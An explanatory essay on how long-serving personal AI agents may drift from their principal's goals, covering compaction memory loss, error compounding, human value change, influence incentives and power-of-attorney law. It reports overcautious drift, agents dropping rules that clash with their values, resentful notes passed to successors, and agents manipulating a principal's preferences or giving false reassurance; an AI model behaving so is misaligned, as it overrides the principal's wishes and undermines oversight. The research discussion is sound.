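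A long-lived agent will also go through compaction many times. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a test of repeated compaction on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received ten facts at the start and then audited files for hours. Without a separate memory store, 106 of the 108 summaries produced by compaction contained none of the ten facts. With a store that fed the facts back in, 53 of 138 summaries contained all ten and the other 85 contained none.

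It's unclear whether the losses keep growing. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), retention of the most durable kind of memory fell to 62% after three rounds of compaction. If every round lost the same share, less than 1% would remain after thirty rounds. But in an experiment with twelve facts in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), summaries lost about half the facts however often compaction happened, which doesn't look like steady compounding. An agent that could look up the original text recalled about 95% throughout. Keeping the originals therefore seems well worth the storage, though the agent still has to recognize when to consult them.

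A summary can also keep a fact but lose its source. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), an agent has to work out after compaction what it had intended and which of its beliefs it had established. Suppose a summary contains the line "prefers to stay in". After two more summaries, nobody can tell whether the principal said so, the agent guessed it, or the principal stayed in only because the agent had declined all the invitations.

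#### Drift that survives the summary

If compaction can wipe out instructions, it might also wipe out bad habits. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real, donated sessions, mostly coding. At various points in each session, they made a copy, asked it a short unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the session. Many models reply in a fresh chat that they have no preferences, but after hours of work the same models may answer "Python" and explain why.

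A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. Ding and colleagues compared the scores with those from meaningless filler text of the same length. In one long session, the scores of 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points. Across all 57 sessions, which contained 169 compactions, the average change from just before a compaction to just after it was −0.03 points, so compaction neither reset the drift nor made it worse.

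These results concern how an agent speaks, and an agent can mention Python while still pursuing the right goal. The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Scores from five judge models differed even in the direction of the average shift, though they were fairly consistent about which models shifted most. A separate test on an open model, Qwen3-32B, found the effect in all 57 sessions.

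Together with Chen's results, this suggests that an agent's instructions are easier to lose than its habits. A principal may state a rule only once, so a single careless summary can remove it, while the agent's habits show in almost everything it has written, including the summary. Nobody seems to have tested both effects in the same agent, but if the pattern holds, compaction would tend to preserve the drift and discard the instruction that could correct it.

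The effect also differs greatly between current models. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted at all, and Fable 5.1 fell somewhere in between. Moving an agent from one company's model to another's may therefore change its tendency to drift, even if nothing else changes. Adding one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested. Much of that seems to be a general effect of reminders, since other kinds worked about as well.

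#### Notes to a future self

Some agents write notes for their later sessions. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) studied whether an agent's experience at work ends up in such notes. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarize a technical document.

Hall and Nguyen varied how managers treated the agents. For half of the agents, managers accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. The other half did adequate work, but managers rejected it five or six times, explaining only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". Hall and Nguyen also varied whether pay was equal, whether the manager was polite, and whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

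After the repetitive, grinding work, agents were more likely to express doubts about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. When asked to write instructions for future agents, they sometimes passed these attitudes on. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal, but to do the task as given if there were none.

Hall and Nguyen think the models may be acting out a character that fits the situation, and they do not claim that the agents are conscious. They measured what the agents wrote, which may not affect how well the agents work. Still, a written note is the one part of a session that an agent's successors are sure to take seriously. If a principal turns down six restaurant suggestions with just "no", the agent might write "dislikes being asked, just choose", and its successors would stop asking.

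Other evidence suggests that such notes can have lasting effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with permanent memory, describes a study in which a biased evaluator's judgments entered a shared memory and affected later agents that used it. The study found no safe level of contamination, even with an idealized process for tidying up the memory.

### Do small errors add up?

Most of these changes would be minor on any one day. How far they would take an agent from its goal over thirty years depends on how each day's error relates to the next day's.

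Suppose each day brings an independent 0.1% chance of a failure that permanently ruins the arrangement. Thirty years is 10,950 days, so the chance of avoiding such a failure throughout is 0.999^10,950, or about 2 in 100,000. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula: if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that every step succeeds falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With p at 0.999, that chance falls to 50% after 693 days, or just under two years. For a 50% chance of thirty years without a failure, the daily risk would have to be about 0.006%, or one in 16,000.

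This calculation is the most pessimistic one because it assumes every failure is permanent. A principal can correct most mistakes, such as a declined invitation or a wrongly cancelled subscription. A better model of gradual drift treats the agent's working goal as a point on a line, where zero is exactly what the principal wants. Each day the point moves one step left or right at random. The steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 105 steps after thirty years.

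Now suppose that something also pulls the agent back each day by a tenth of its distance from zero. The pull grows with the distance until it balances the random steps. The typical distance then levels off within a few weeks at 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3 steps, and is the same after thirty years as after one.

The steps may also lean in one direction, such as toward caution. The last column of the table shows the average distance if each day's step leans that way by a tenth of a step.

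| Daily pull back | Typical distance after 1 year, random steps only | Typical distance after 30 years, random steps only | Average distance after 30 years due to the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 105 | 1,095 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 22 | 100 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 |

Even weak correction toward the intended goal greatly reduces drift. Without correction, a small consistent bias does far more harm than random error ten times its size. The correction has to come from somewhere, and the most obvious source is a principal who checks the agent and corrects it.

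Some evidence suggests that models drift more readily toward some goals than others. In the fund experiment, agents drifted much more readily from profit toward lower emissions than the reverse, although Arike and colleagues could not rule out that differences in the wording of the messages caused this. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents abandoned rules that conflicted with their strongly held values and kept rules that agreed with them. If models are trained to be careful, an agent might stop following "let me take my own risks" sooner than "keep me safe". This is a guess, but it would explain the overprotective characters in *LifeKeeper Diaries*.

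Repeated rewriting can also pull a goal toward the wrong place. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models passed a text along a chain, each rewriting what it had received. Properties such as positivity and toxicity tended to move toward particular levels, called attractors, which depended on the model, its instructions and the original text. If an agent rewrote its description of the principal every month, the description could settle in the same way. It would then be stable, but it might fit the model's stereotype of a 70-year-old better than it fits the principal. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion builds up over repeated rewriting, mainly in chains of translation, and that less randomness and tighter instructions reduce it.

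### Which pattern do language models follow?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether drift levels off. In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, a word limit) while new requests pushed them to be more conversational. In another, models played customers with fixed goals who were shopping or booking flights. At each turn, Dongre and colleagues measured how far the model's predicted words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for keeping to the goal.

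The difference moved around a roughly steady level instead of continuing to grow, and reminding the model of its goal lowered the average difference by 6% to 12% in the customer task. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift is a controllable equilibrium with a restoring force. As evidence, they show that a high value at one turn tends to be followed by a fall.

High values tended to be followed by a fall, but this doesn't show that anything was pulling the models back. If each turn's value were independent noise around a fixed average, the same pattern would appear, because the value after a high one would probably be closer to the average. In a graph of the change against the current value, such noise gives a slope of −1, and four of the six slopes in the study lie between −0.95 and −1.25. The results are still decent evidence against steady accumulation, but eight or ten turns with models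 from 2024 and early 2025 is very little evidence for a claim about decades.

*ContextEcho* studied much longer sessions and also found that the change in manner did not build up steadily. It was present by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. For some models it appeared almost immediately.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's mistakes can cause further mistakes as well as accumulate. They gave models the easy task of adding up numbers from a list one at a time, and edited the record to contain more or fewer past mistakes. The more mistakes a model's record contained, the more the model made, so a few chance errors could lead to others. Larger models were also affected. Models that reason before answering, as nearly all leading models now do, were largely unaffected. Some caution is still warranted, because some reasoning models in the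 fund handovers had trouble undoing a predecessor's choices even when they knew the goal.

Drawing on METR's measurements, Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work a task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. In 2026 he concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. If so, a long-serving agent that got through its early years would become steadily safer.

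*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the measurements can't establish this. Suppose half of all personal agents never fail and the other half have a 0.2% chance of failing each day. The average daily failure rate starts at 0.1%, as before. As the agents that can fail drop out, the failure rate among those remaining falls toward zero, even though no agent has improved. About half of the agents also get through thirty years without a failure, instead of the 2 in 100,000 calculated earlier.

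Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. If this holds more widely, an agent's error rate in a one-week trial would be lower than its error rate on the same errands in a job with a much longer record to read.

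Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers for *The Horizon Gap* and found no general theory of how agents degrade over long tasks. They regard independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. They base this partly on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. The more capable models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it failed badly and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. The models tested are now old, but the results fit the mixture of good and bad agents better than a gradual decline.

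That shape would make an agent's past record quite informative. In the mixture above, an agent has about a 67% chance of being one of the good ones after one clean year, and over 99.9% after ten. But this holds only if the agent stays the same. If its developer replaced the model in year nine, most of those clean years came from the earlier model, and the principal has perhaps a year of evidence about the current one.

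## How the person's own values change, and how the agent can change them

Even if an agent's goal were complete and never drifted, the agent would still be following instructions from a younger version of the person it acts for. How much that matters depends on how much people's values change over the years and how much of that change the agent causes.

### How much people change

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important they find certain ideals, such as security, achievement or making their own choices. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The youngest generation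 changed most (0.48 on average) and the Baby Boomers changed least (0.64).

Much of that change is probably noise. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people kept their place relative to others on each value. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.44 over the full twelve years, but it was only 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart. Most of the apparent instability therefore appears within the first few years, when few people can have rebuilt their values. Passing moods and imprecise questionnaires are likelier causes. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of how stable people's values are over the period once this noise is removed.

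*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) studied 242 German peace activists and sympathizers over 18 years and 7,833 members of the general German population, some of them over 26 years. Between 42% and 55% of the variation in values came from the same people giving different answers in different years. Steady trends explained only about 3% to 10% of the variation. Between the ages of about 28 and 46, the activists came to care slightly more about order, politeness and tradition, with their average score rising from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale.

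An agent therefore can't predict what its principal will want at 70 from how people's values change on average. The average trend also makes the agent's influence harder to see. If many people grow more attached to order and security with age anyway, a principal whose agent has spent twenty years steering them toward caution may look much like anyone else of that age.

Long studies of this kind are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only these two as having a true lifespan approach, and neither reaches thirty years. The German participants were still under about 50 when the data ended, so the Dutch figures are the better guide for a principal who switches the agent on at 45. Those figures are fairly reassuring, because average values changed less in the older generations and not at all in the oldest.

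### Whether people see it coming

A principal who expected to change could allow for it when stating the goal, but Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people mostly expect to stay as they are. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women who came to the study through a television show's website. Some recalled what they had been like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. Quoidbach and colleagues compared, for example, the predictions of 40-year-olds with the memories of 50-year-olds, since both concern the decade from 40 to 50.

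At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The regression coefficient for this difference had a magnitude of 0.14 for personality, 0.46 for core values and 0.19 for preferences such as a favourite food or hobby. The difference in values and preferences shrank with age but was still present in people over 50.

Bad memories could produce the same result as bad predictions. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used personality data on 3,808 Americans who took the same test twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of stability that equals 1 when nothing changes, these people scored 0.52. People recalling their past selves scored 0.51, and people predicting their future selves scored 0.65. People therefore seem to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change, although the Americans tested twice took a different personality test from the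 people recalling and predicting.

In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, finds this evidence weaker than it looks. The concert prices may be an unfair comparison, because people know whether their old favourite went on to make bad albums. A more serious objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose someone rates their own sociability at 4 out of 7 and thinks it equally likely to be 3 or 5 in ten years. Their best single guess is 4. That counts as predicting no change, so they would appear to have the illusion even though their forecast is sensible and they are sure they will change by a point.

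Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated part of this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which people could answer without specifying a direction, and found the same gap. But those answers about the past rely on a vague impression. Their questions about best friends rely on much firmer memories, but have a weakness similar to the one Jarrett describes, because "the same friend" is still the right prediction when a friendship has a 40% chance of fading.

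Following the same people over time is a better test, and it has produced a dispute. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data from 2,390 Americans surveyed three times, roughly nine years apart. When these people predicted how much their satisfaction with life would change, 38% were accurate, 26% expected too much change and 36% expected too little.

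Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the surveys in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and reached the opposite conclusion. Average satisfaction had hardly changed, but individuals' satisfaction had risen or fallen by more than they predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that the answer depends on whether the direction of change is counted. When direction is ignored, people's satisfaction changed by 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale, against a predicted 0.82. When it is included, people on average expected too much improvement. The 0.15-point gap is small, and uncertainty about direction could explain it here too.

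Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime and compared the answers with eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people. The Americans rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the other characteristics, but in the surveys the traits changed as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and often more.

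The tendency may not be universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change in the future than they remembered from the past, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

The dispute probably makes little difference to someone instructing an agent. Whether they underestimate how much they will change over the next thirty years or can't tell which way they will change, they are likely to write down a goal that fits them today.

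### A model in which the goal can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In a *Markov decision process*, the usual model of an AI agent, the agent takes an action in some state, moves to a new state and receives a reward from a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. For example, if the agent shows the person articles about climbing accidents for a month, it may change what the person wants to do at weekends.

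In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The earlier Alice and the later Alice can each score everything the assistant might do over the whole period, including the part the other lives through. Under the earlier Alice's scores, the best policy (the assistant's complete plan for what to do in each situation) is to refuse, while under the later Alice's it is to order the food.

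Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best according to every version of the person that could come about. More data about Alice would not resolve this conflict, because they already assume that the agent knows every reward function and exactly how each action would change her.

The mathematics also can't always settle which version of the person is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that looks welcome or unwelcome. For example, the same model could describe an agent that draws its principal into a conspiracy theory they would have despised, or one that draws them into running, which they hate for a month and then love for years. Most people would want only the second kind of influence.

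### Eight candidate objectives

An ordinary agent maximizes a sum of rewards, one for each step. If the reward function can change, someone has to choose which state of mind θ to use in scoring each step. *Real-time reward* uses the person's state of mind at that step, *initial reward* uses the first state of mind throughout, and *final reward* uses the last one throughout. Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others.

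| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The principal at each step, judging that step | The agent gains by making the principal easier to please |
| Final reward | The principal at the end, judging every step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The principal at the start, judging every step | Old wishes get locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
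| Natural shifts reward | The person the principal would have become without the agent | The agent can't help the principal improve on that person, and may still change them for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the agent must leave the course of the principal's preferences unchanged | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The principal now, judging only the next step | The agent is less capable, and quick kinds of influence still pay |
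| Privileged reward | One version of the principal that somebody picks as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and the agent may still push the principal away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the principal could become, each of which must do at least as well as with an idle agent | Often only an idle agent qualifies |

Some of these resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks is close to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at the time, even if they wanted something else a year earlier. Chatbot developers often train on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward because the raters judge after the chatbot has had a chance to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

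An agent that optimizes initial reward can have a reason to change the principal's wishes, even though it ignores the later ones. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he dislikes it, and he scores every further step at −10. Under his original preferences, the best policy is still to turn him into a poet and keep him one indefinitely, so the assistant would change his preferences to satisfy the old ones and then disregard the new ones.

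There is some reason to hold Derek to his original goal. The first Derek knew he might be unhappy and wanted to be a poet anyway, and some poets would be grateful for an assistant that kept them writing. But an assistant following initial reward would respond to thirty years of misery the same way it responds to a bad month.

Initial reward can also hold people to the values they had on an untypical day. Suppose a principal switches on the agent just after a heart attack, when they want to avoid every possible risk. Two years later, they begin to regain their confidence. Under the original scoring, the agent should make them anxious again if it can. Asking them to restate their goal every few years may not fix this, because a principal the agent has kept anxious will sincerely repeat the original instruction.

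Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". The agent may change the principal only if every possible version of them would rate the result at least as highly as having the agent do nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. A personal agent would probably still have plenty to do under this rule, since few future selves would object to a renewed prescription or a corrected bill. But the rule would block it from acting on nearly everything that makes the principal's old age differ from their middle age. Every possible version has a veto, even one that only the agent's own bad behaviour could produce.

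### When influence pays

An agent has an *influence incentive* when every policy that maximizes its score makes the principal's preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Bob dislikes the theories at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at +100.

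The table lists the running totals if the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. A step where it leaves him alone counts as zero here.

| Steps of influence | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored throughout by the original Bob | Scored throughout by the final Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10,950 (one a day for thirty years) | +1,094,800 | −1,095,000 | +1,095,000 |

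Influencing Bob raises the system's score immediately under final reward. Under real-time reward, it makes no net difference at the second step and raises the score from the third step on. After thirty years, the real-time score is almost exactly the negative of the score the original Bob would give.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward, for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the agent can permanently switch them from the first to the second. The changed person scores the agent after the switch, and the original person scores it if the switch never happens. If the best average score per step that the agent could get is higher in the first case by any fixed amount, an agent with a long enough horizon will make the switch. It loses reward once, when it changes the person, but gains the difference at every later step.

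Suppose a person loves climbing, and their agent scores well when they report being content. The agent could spend two years talking them out of one trip after another. It would lose 1,000 points because of the arguments, but the person would then lose interest in climbing and be content with any weekend, which would earn the agent one extra point a day. The agent would recover the lost points less than five years after it started. An agent that plans only one year ahead has no reason to do this, but one that plans thirty years ahead would gain more than 9,000 points.

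The theorem shows only that such an agent will change the person, and the change may be welcome. Helping someone give up smoking also involves months of misery followed by years of relief. The agent's score would be much the same in both cases.

A shorter horizon would save the climber, but it makes other kinds of influence more attractive, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait. A user rates a clickbait recommendation highly at first, then becomes disillusioned and rates all later recommendations lower. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait every time, because the lower ratings always fall outside its horizon. A system that looks further ahead avoids it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A personal agent scored on how pleased its principal is with each reply has a similar incentive to give false reassurance, such as telling them that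 a mole on their back is probably nothing.

In training, an agent can't practise influence that lasts longer than its horizon. Nobody trains agents on whole human lives, so today's agents have little chance to learn a campaign of influence that takes years. This gives some protection for now, though a capable planner might work out such a campaign without practising it first.

### Influence without a plan

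An agent can also change its principal's values without any incentive to do so. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated a person who chose between the same four options 10,000 times. The options were equally rewarding on average, and the value the person placed on each one drifted at random to represent the influence of the rest of the world. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four about equally often.

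Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommends the option it predicts the person will value most. Each recommendation also makes the person value that option slightly more. Although this nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, the person ended up choosing one option almost exclusively. The random influences partly cancel out, as in goal drift, but the nudges tend to strengthen the option the person already values most, which makes the AI more likely to recommend it again.

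The simulated AI was truthful, knew the person's initial values and had no aims of its own. The person collected more reward than they would have without the AI, because they had come to value their one remaining option so highly. Anyone judging the AI by its user's satisfaction would call it a success.

Luck may partly determine which option wins. In a simpler simulation, the AI only watched a person choose at random between four options that were equally good on average. One always gave 1 point, and the others gave 4, 10 or 100 points, but less often. The AI rated the 10-point option best 31% of the time and the 100-point option best only 18% of the time, purely because of when the points happened to arrive. If the four options were ways to spend a Saturday, a principal could spend thirty years of Saturdays gardening because a few early afternoons happened to go well.

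Mitelut and colleagues tried two ways to keep an AI from narrowing a person's choices. Having the AI keep working from the person's initial values reduced the narrowing but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option worked better.

Mitelut and colleagues built the self-reinforcing loop into their simulation, which had no human participants. The simulation therefore shows how little influence such a loop needs, but not whether real assistants create one.

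Psychology gives some reason to expect that an agent could change a person's values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences form. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their initial preference was weak. People are also more willing to accept a medical treatment if they hear its survival rate than if they hear the equivalent death rate. Similarly, an agent that asks "Shall I tell them you're busy on Friday?" is likely to get a different answer from one that asks "Would you like to see them on Friday?" If the person agrees to stay in, they may also like quiet Fridays slightly more afterwards.

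Kanwal and Tran also describe experiments on large platforms. Researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and found shifts in the emotions the users expressed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarized and reported greater wellbeing. These results show that software can influence people without trying to persuade them. But the studies concern feeds, and emotions in posts and political views over a few weeks are not the same as lasting values. An assistant would know one person much better than a feed does, and would take part in more of their decisions. The most relevant experiment would need people who have lived with a personal agent for ten years, and no such agent has existed that long.

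### Whose wishes the agent should follow

When a person's values change, the simplest answer is for the agent to follow the current ones, because the present person has to live with the result. Overruling a competent 78-year-old because of what they wanted at 45 is hard to defend. But present wishes are a good guide only if the agent hasn't spent years shaping them, and an agent that scores well by satisfying those wishes has a reason to shape them.

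An earlier self has the strongest claim when it foresaw how the person would change. Alice asked for refusals because she expected to weaken, and people already make similar binding arrangements, such as advance directives for medical care. The claim is much weaker when the earlier self didn't consider the change. Someone who asked at 45 to live as long as possible probably wasn't imagining spending some of those years in a hospital ward.

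The agent could instead do what the principal would want after careful reflection, with full information and no bad reasoning. This is a form of privileged reward, and it fits how people often talk about their own mistakes ("if I'd thought about it properly"). But someone has to work out what this idealized principal would want. If the agent does it, the real principal can hardly check the answer, because any disagreement could just mean they haven't reflected enough. Derek's problem can also return, because doing what the idealized principal wants may turn the real one into someone who hates it.

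In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption, shared by all these answers, that an agent should satisfy some set of preferences. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so it isn't enough to ask what someone prefers without asking why. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

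When Alice asks for fast food, a good assistant would probably remind her once of what she said, then order it. Doctors and carers make decisions like this all the time without a theory of which self's wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other acceptably even when it is unclear what would be most helpful.

Professional standards seem the most practical answer for everyday decisions, but they are less useful against slow influence. A standard can forbid an agent to lie to its principal or cut them off from their friends. It is much harder to write one that rules out 10,000 individually proper suggestions that all lean slightly toward staying at home. There are also few existing standards to borrow, because no human profession has had one assistant manage somebody's diary, money and medical appointments for thirty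 years.

Kanwal and Tran focus on that slow influence. They think an assistant will inevitably change the person it serves, and they object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their approach, the agent pursues its best estimate of the principal's wellbeing, subject to five limits on how the principal changes along the way:

- *Inner coherence.* The agent should avoid setting the principal's momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and deeper values against one another.
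- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end, the principal should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* The principal's preferences should stay fairly close to where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or help from a human.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The agent should not make the principal's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want.
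- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the agent is about what the principal wants, the more it should keep their options open.

None of these limits is enough on its own. Reflective endorsement alone would allow what happened to Bob, since a convinced conspiracy theorist doesn't regret becoming one, but bounded influence and epistemic integrity would probably rule it out. Empowerment offers some protection against the narrowing that Mitelut and colleagues simulated, as long as the agent remains uncertain about the person's values. The AI in their simulation was not uncertain, because it took its estimate of those values as correct.

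Bounded influence is hard to get right because it can restrict lasting good changes more than brief harmful ones. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap at each step between the preferences expected with the agent and those expected under the baseline, then limit the sum of these gaps. Suppose one agent introduces its principal to painting, which they love for thirty years, and another gets its principal hooked on gambling for two years. If the two changes are equally large while they last, the painting adds fifteen times as much to the sum. A limit tight enough to prevent the gambling would therefore forbid the painting as well.

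The right baseline is also unclear. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that minimal intervention is the wrong comparison for someone whose preferences would otherwise follow an addiction. They present the framework as a sketch, leaving open how to represent preferences and how much change to allow, and they have not tested it on people. Even measuring the change would be difficult for a long-serving agent, because nobody can observe what a 75-year-old principal would have wanted after thirty years without the agent.

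## Writing the goal down

The goal "Keep this person alive and well" leaves out nearly everything the principal cares about. A longer goal can include more of it, and better wording can also reduce drift, as it did in the simulated investment fund, where a few firmer sentences nearly eliminated it. But lawyers have spent centuries writing instructions for people who manage someone else's affairs, and they have never produced a document that covers everything.

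### Why every instruction has gaps

Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it doesn't specify what each side should do in every possible situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and writing out even the foreseeable ones would take too long. Some terms, such as "be kind to my mother", are also useless because no outsider could tell whether anyone had kept them.

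Contracts work anyway because people don't rely on the text alone. Suppose a family hires a housekeeper and asks her to clear out the spare room. Her contract doesn't mention the wedding photographs in the cupboard, but she doesn't throw them out because she knows people value them. If the family later dismisses her and the contract has no notice period, employment law supplies one. If she and the family disagree about what she is owed, a court can decide.

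An AI agent has some of this support. Language models learn shared norms from human writing, and a current one would almost certainly keep the photographs too. This knowledge is probably the best resource an agent has for filling gaps in a written goal. It is least useful when the principal's wishes are unusual, for example if they want the photographs gone after a bitter divorce.

Legal defaults and courts help less with an AI agent, because legislatures wrote the default duties for human agents and a court can't fine or imprison software. Courts also wouldn't want to rule on everyday decisions, such as whether an agent should have accepted a wedding invitation. The principal can settle such questions while they are well, but in a thirty-year arrangement there may be years when they can't.

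In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat the law of human agents as a list of harms to avoid, then look for ways to avoid them in software. Some of the software methods are arguably stronger than the legal ones. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be sued afterwards, whereas an AI agent has to act through interfaces to other companies' systems, which can refuse an unauthorized payment. But Desai and Riedl find nothing in computer science that corresponds to an agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train models to observe these duties. A personal agent would have a conflict of interest if its developer earned a commission from the pharmacy where it orders the principal's prescriptions.

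### Law made for long delegations

The closest legal equivalent to a personal agent is a person acting under a *power of attorney*, a document in which one person (the principal) authorizes another (the agent) to manage their affairs, often after the principal can no longer make decisions. The West Virginia Legislature's *Agent’s duties* follows a model law that many American states have adopted. Whatever the document says, the agent must do what the principal reasonably expects, as far as the agent knows it, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. The agent must also act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. Other duties, including loyalty and record-keeping, apply unless the principal changes them.

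The model law doesn't require the principal to write their expectations down, and Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, sees a risk in doing so. Written expectations can become "frozen in time" and prevent the agent from responding when circumstances change. For situations the principal didn't cover, Whitton recommends a procedure that could go straight into an AI agent's instructions:

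1. Follow the person's specific directions or expressed wishes.
2. If there are none, go by their general statements, past actions and values.
3. If those give no answer, do what people who know and care about them think is best. This can include effects on others that a reasonable person in their position would consider.
4. If nobody knows anything about what they would want, do what would be best for anyone in their situation.

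Courts were filling gaps this way by 1816. In a case from that year that Whitton cites, an English court increased the allowance of an incapacitated person's niece. It reasoned that someone in that person's position would rather pay than be embarrassed by the niece's poverty.

Whitton also describes an imaginary client, Douglas, who gives his wife very broad powers with almost no written guidance. This is sensible because they have made financial decisions together for years. Their oldest son is next in line but knows nothing about those decisions, so Douglas gives him narrower powers. A new model that takes over from an old one is in the son's position, even if the old model had become as well informed as the wife.

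*Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, the British government's guide for England and Wales, distinguishes instructions, which attorneys must follow, from preferences, which they should only bear in mind. One sample instruction forbids attorneys to sell the person's home unless a doctor thinks the person can no longer live independently, while a sample preference is to live within five miles of a sister. The guide recommends words like "must" for instructions and "would like" for preferences, and warns that complicated or badly worded text can make the whole document unworkable. Most people leave the page for instructions and preferences blank and talk to their attorneys instead.

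English law also requires anyone deciding for a person who has lost capacity to consider that person's present wishes and feelings as well as their past ones, and to encourage the person to take part in the decision as far as they can.

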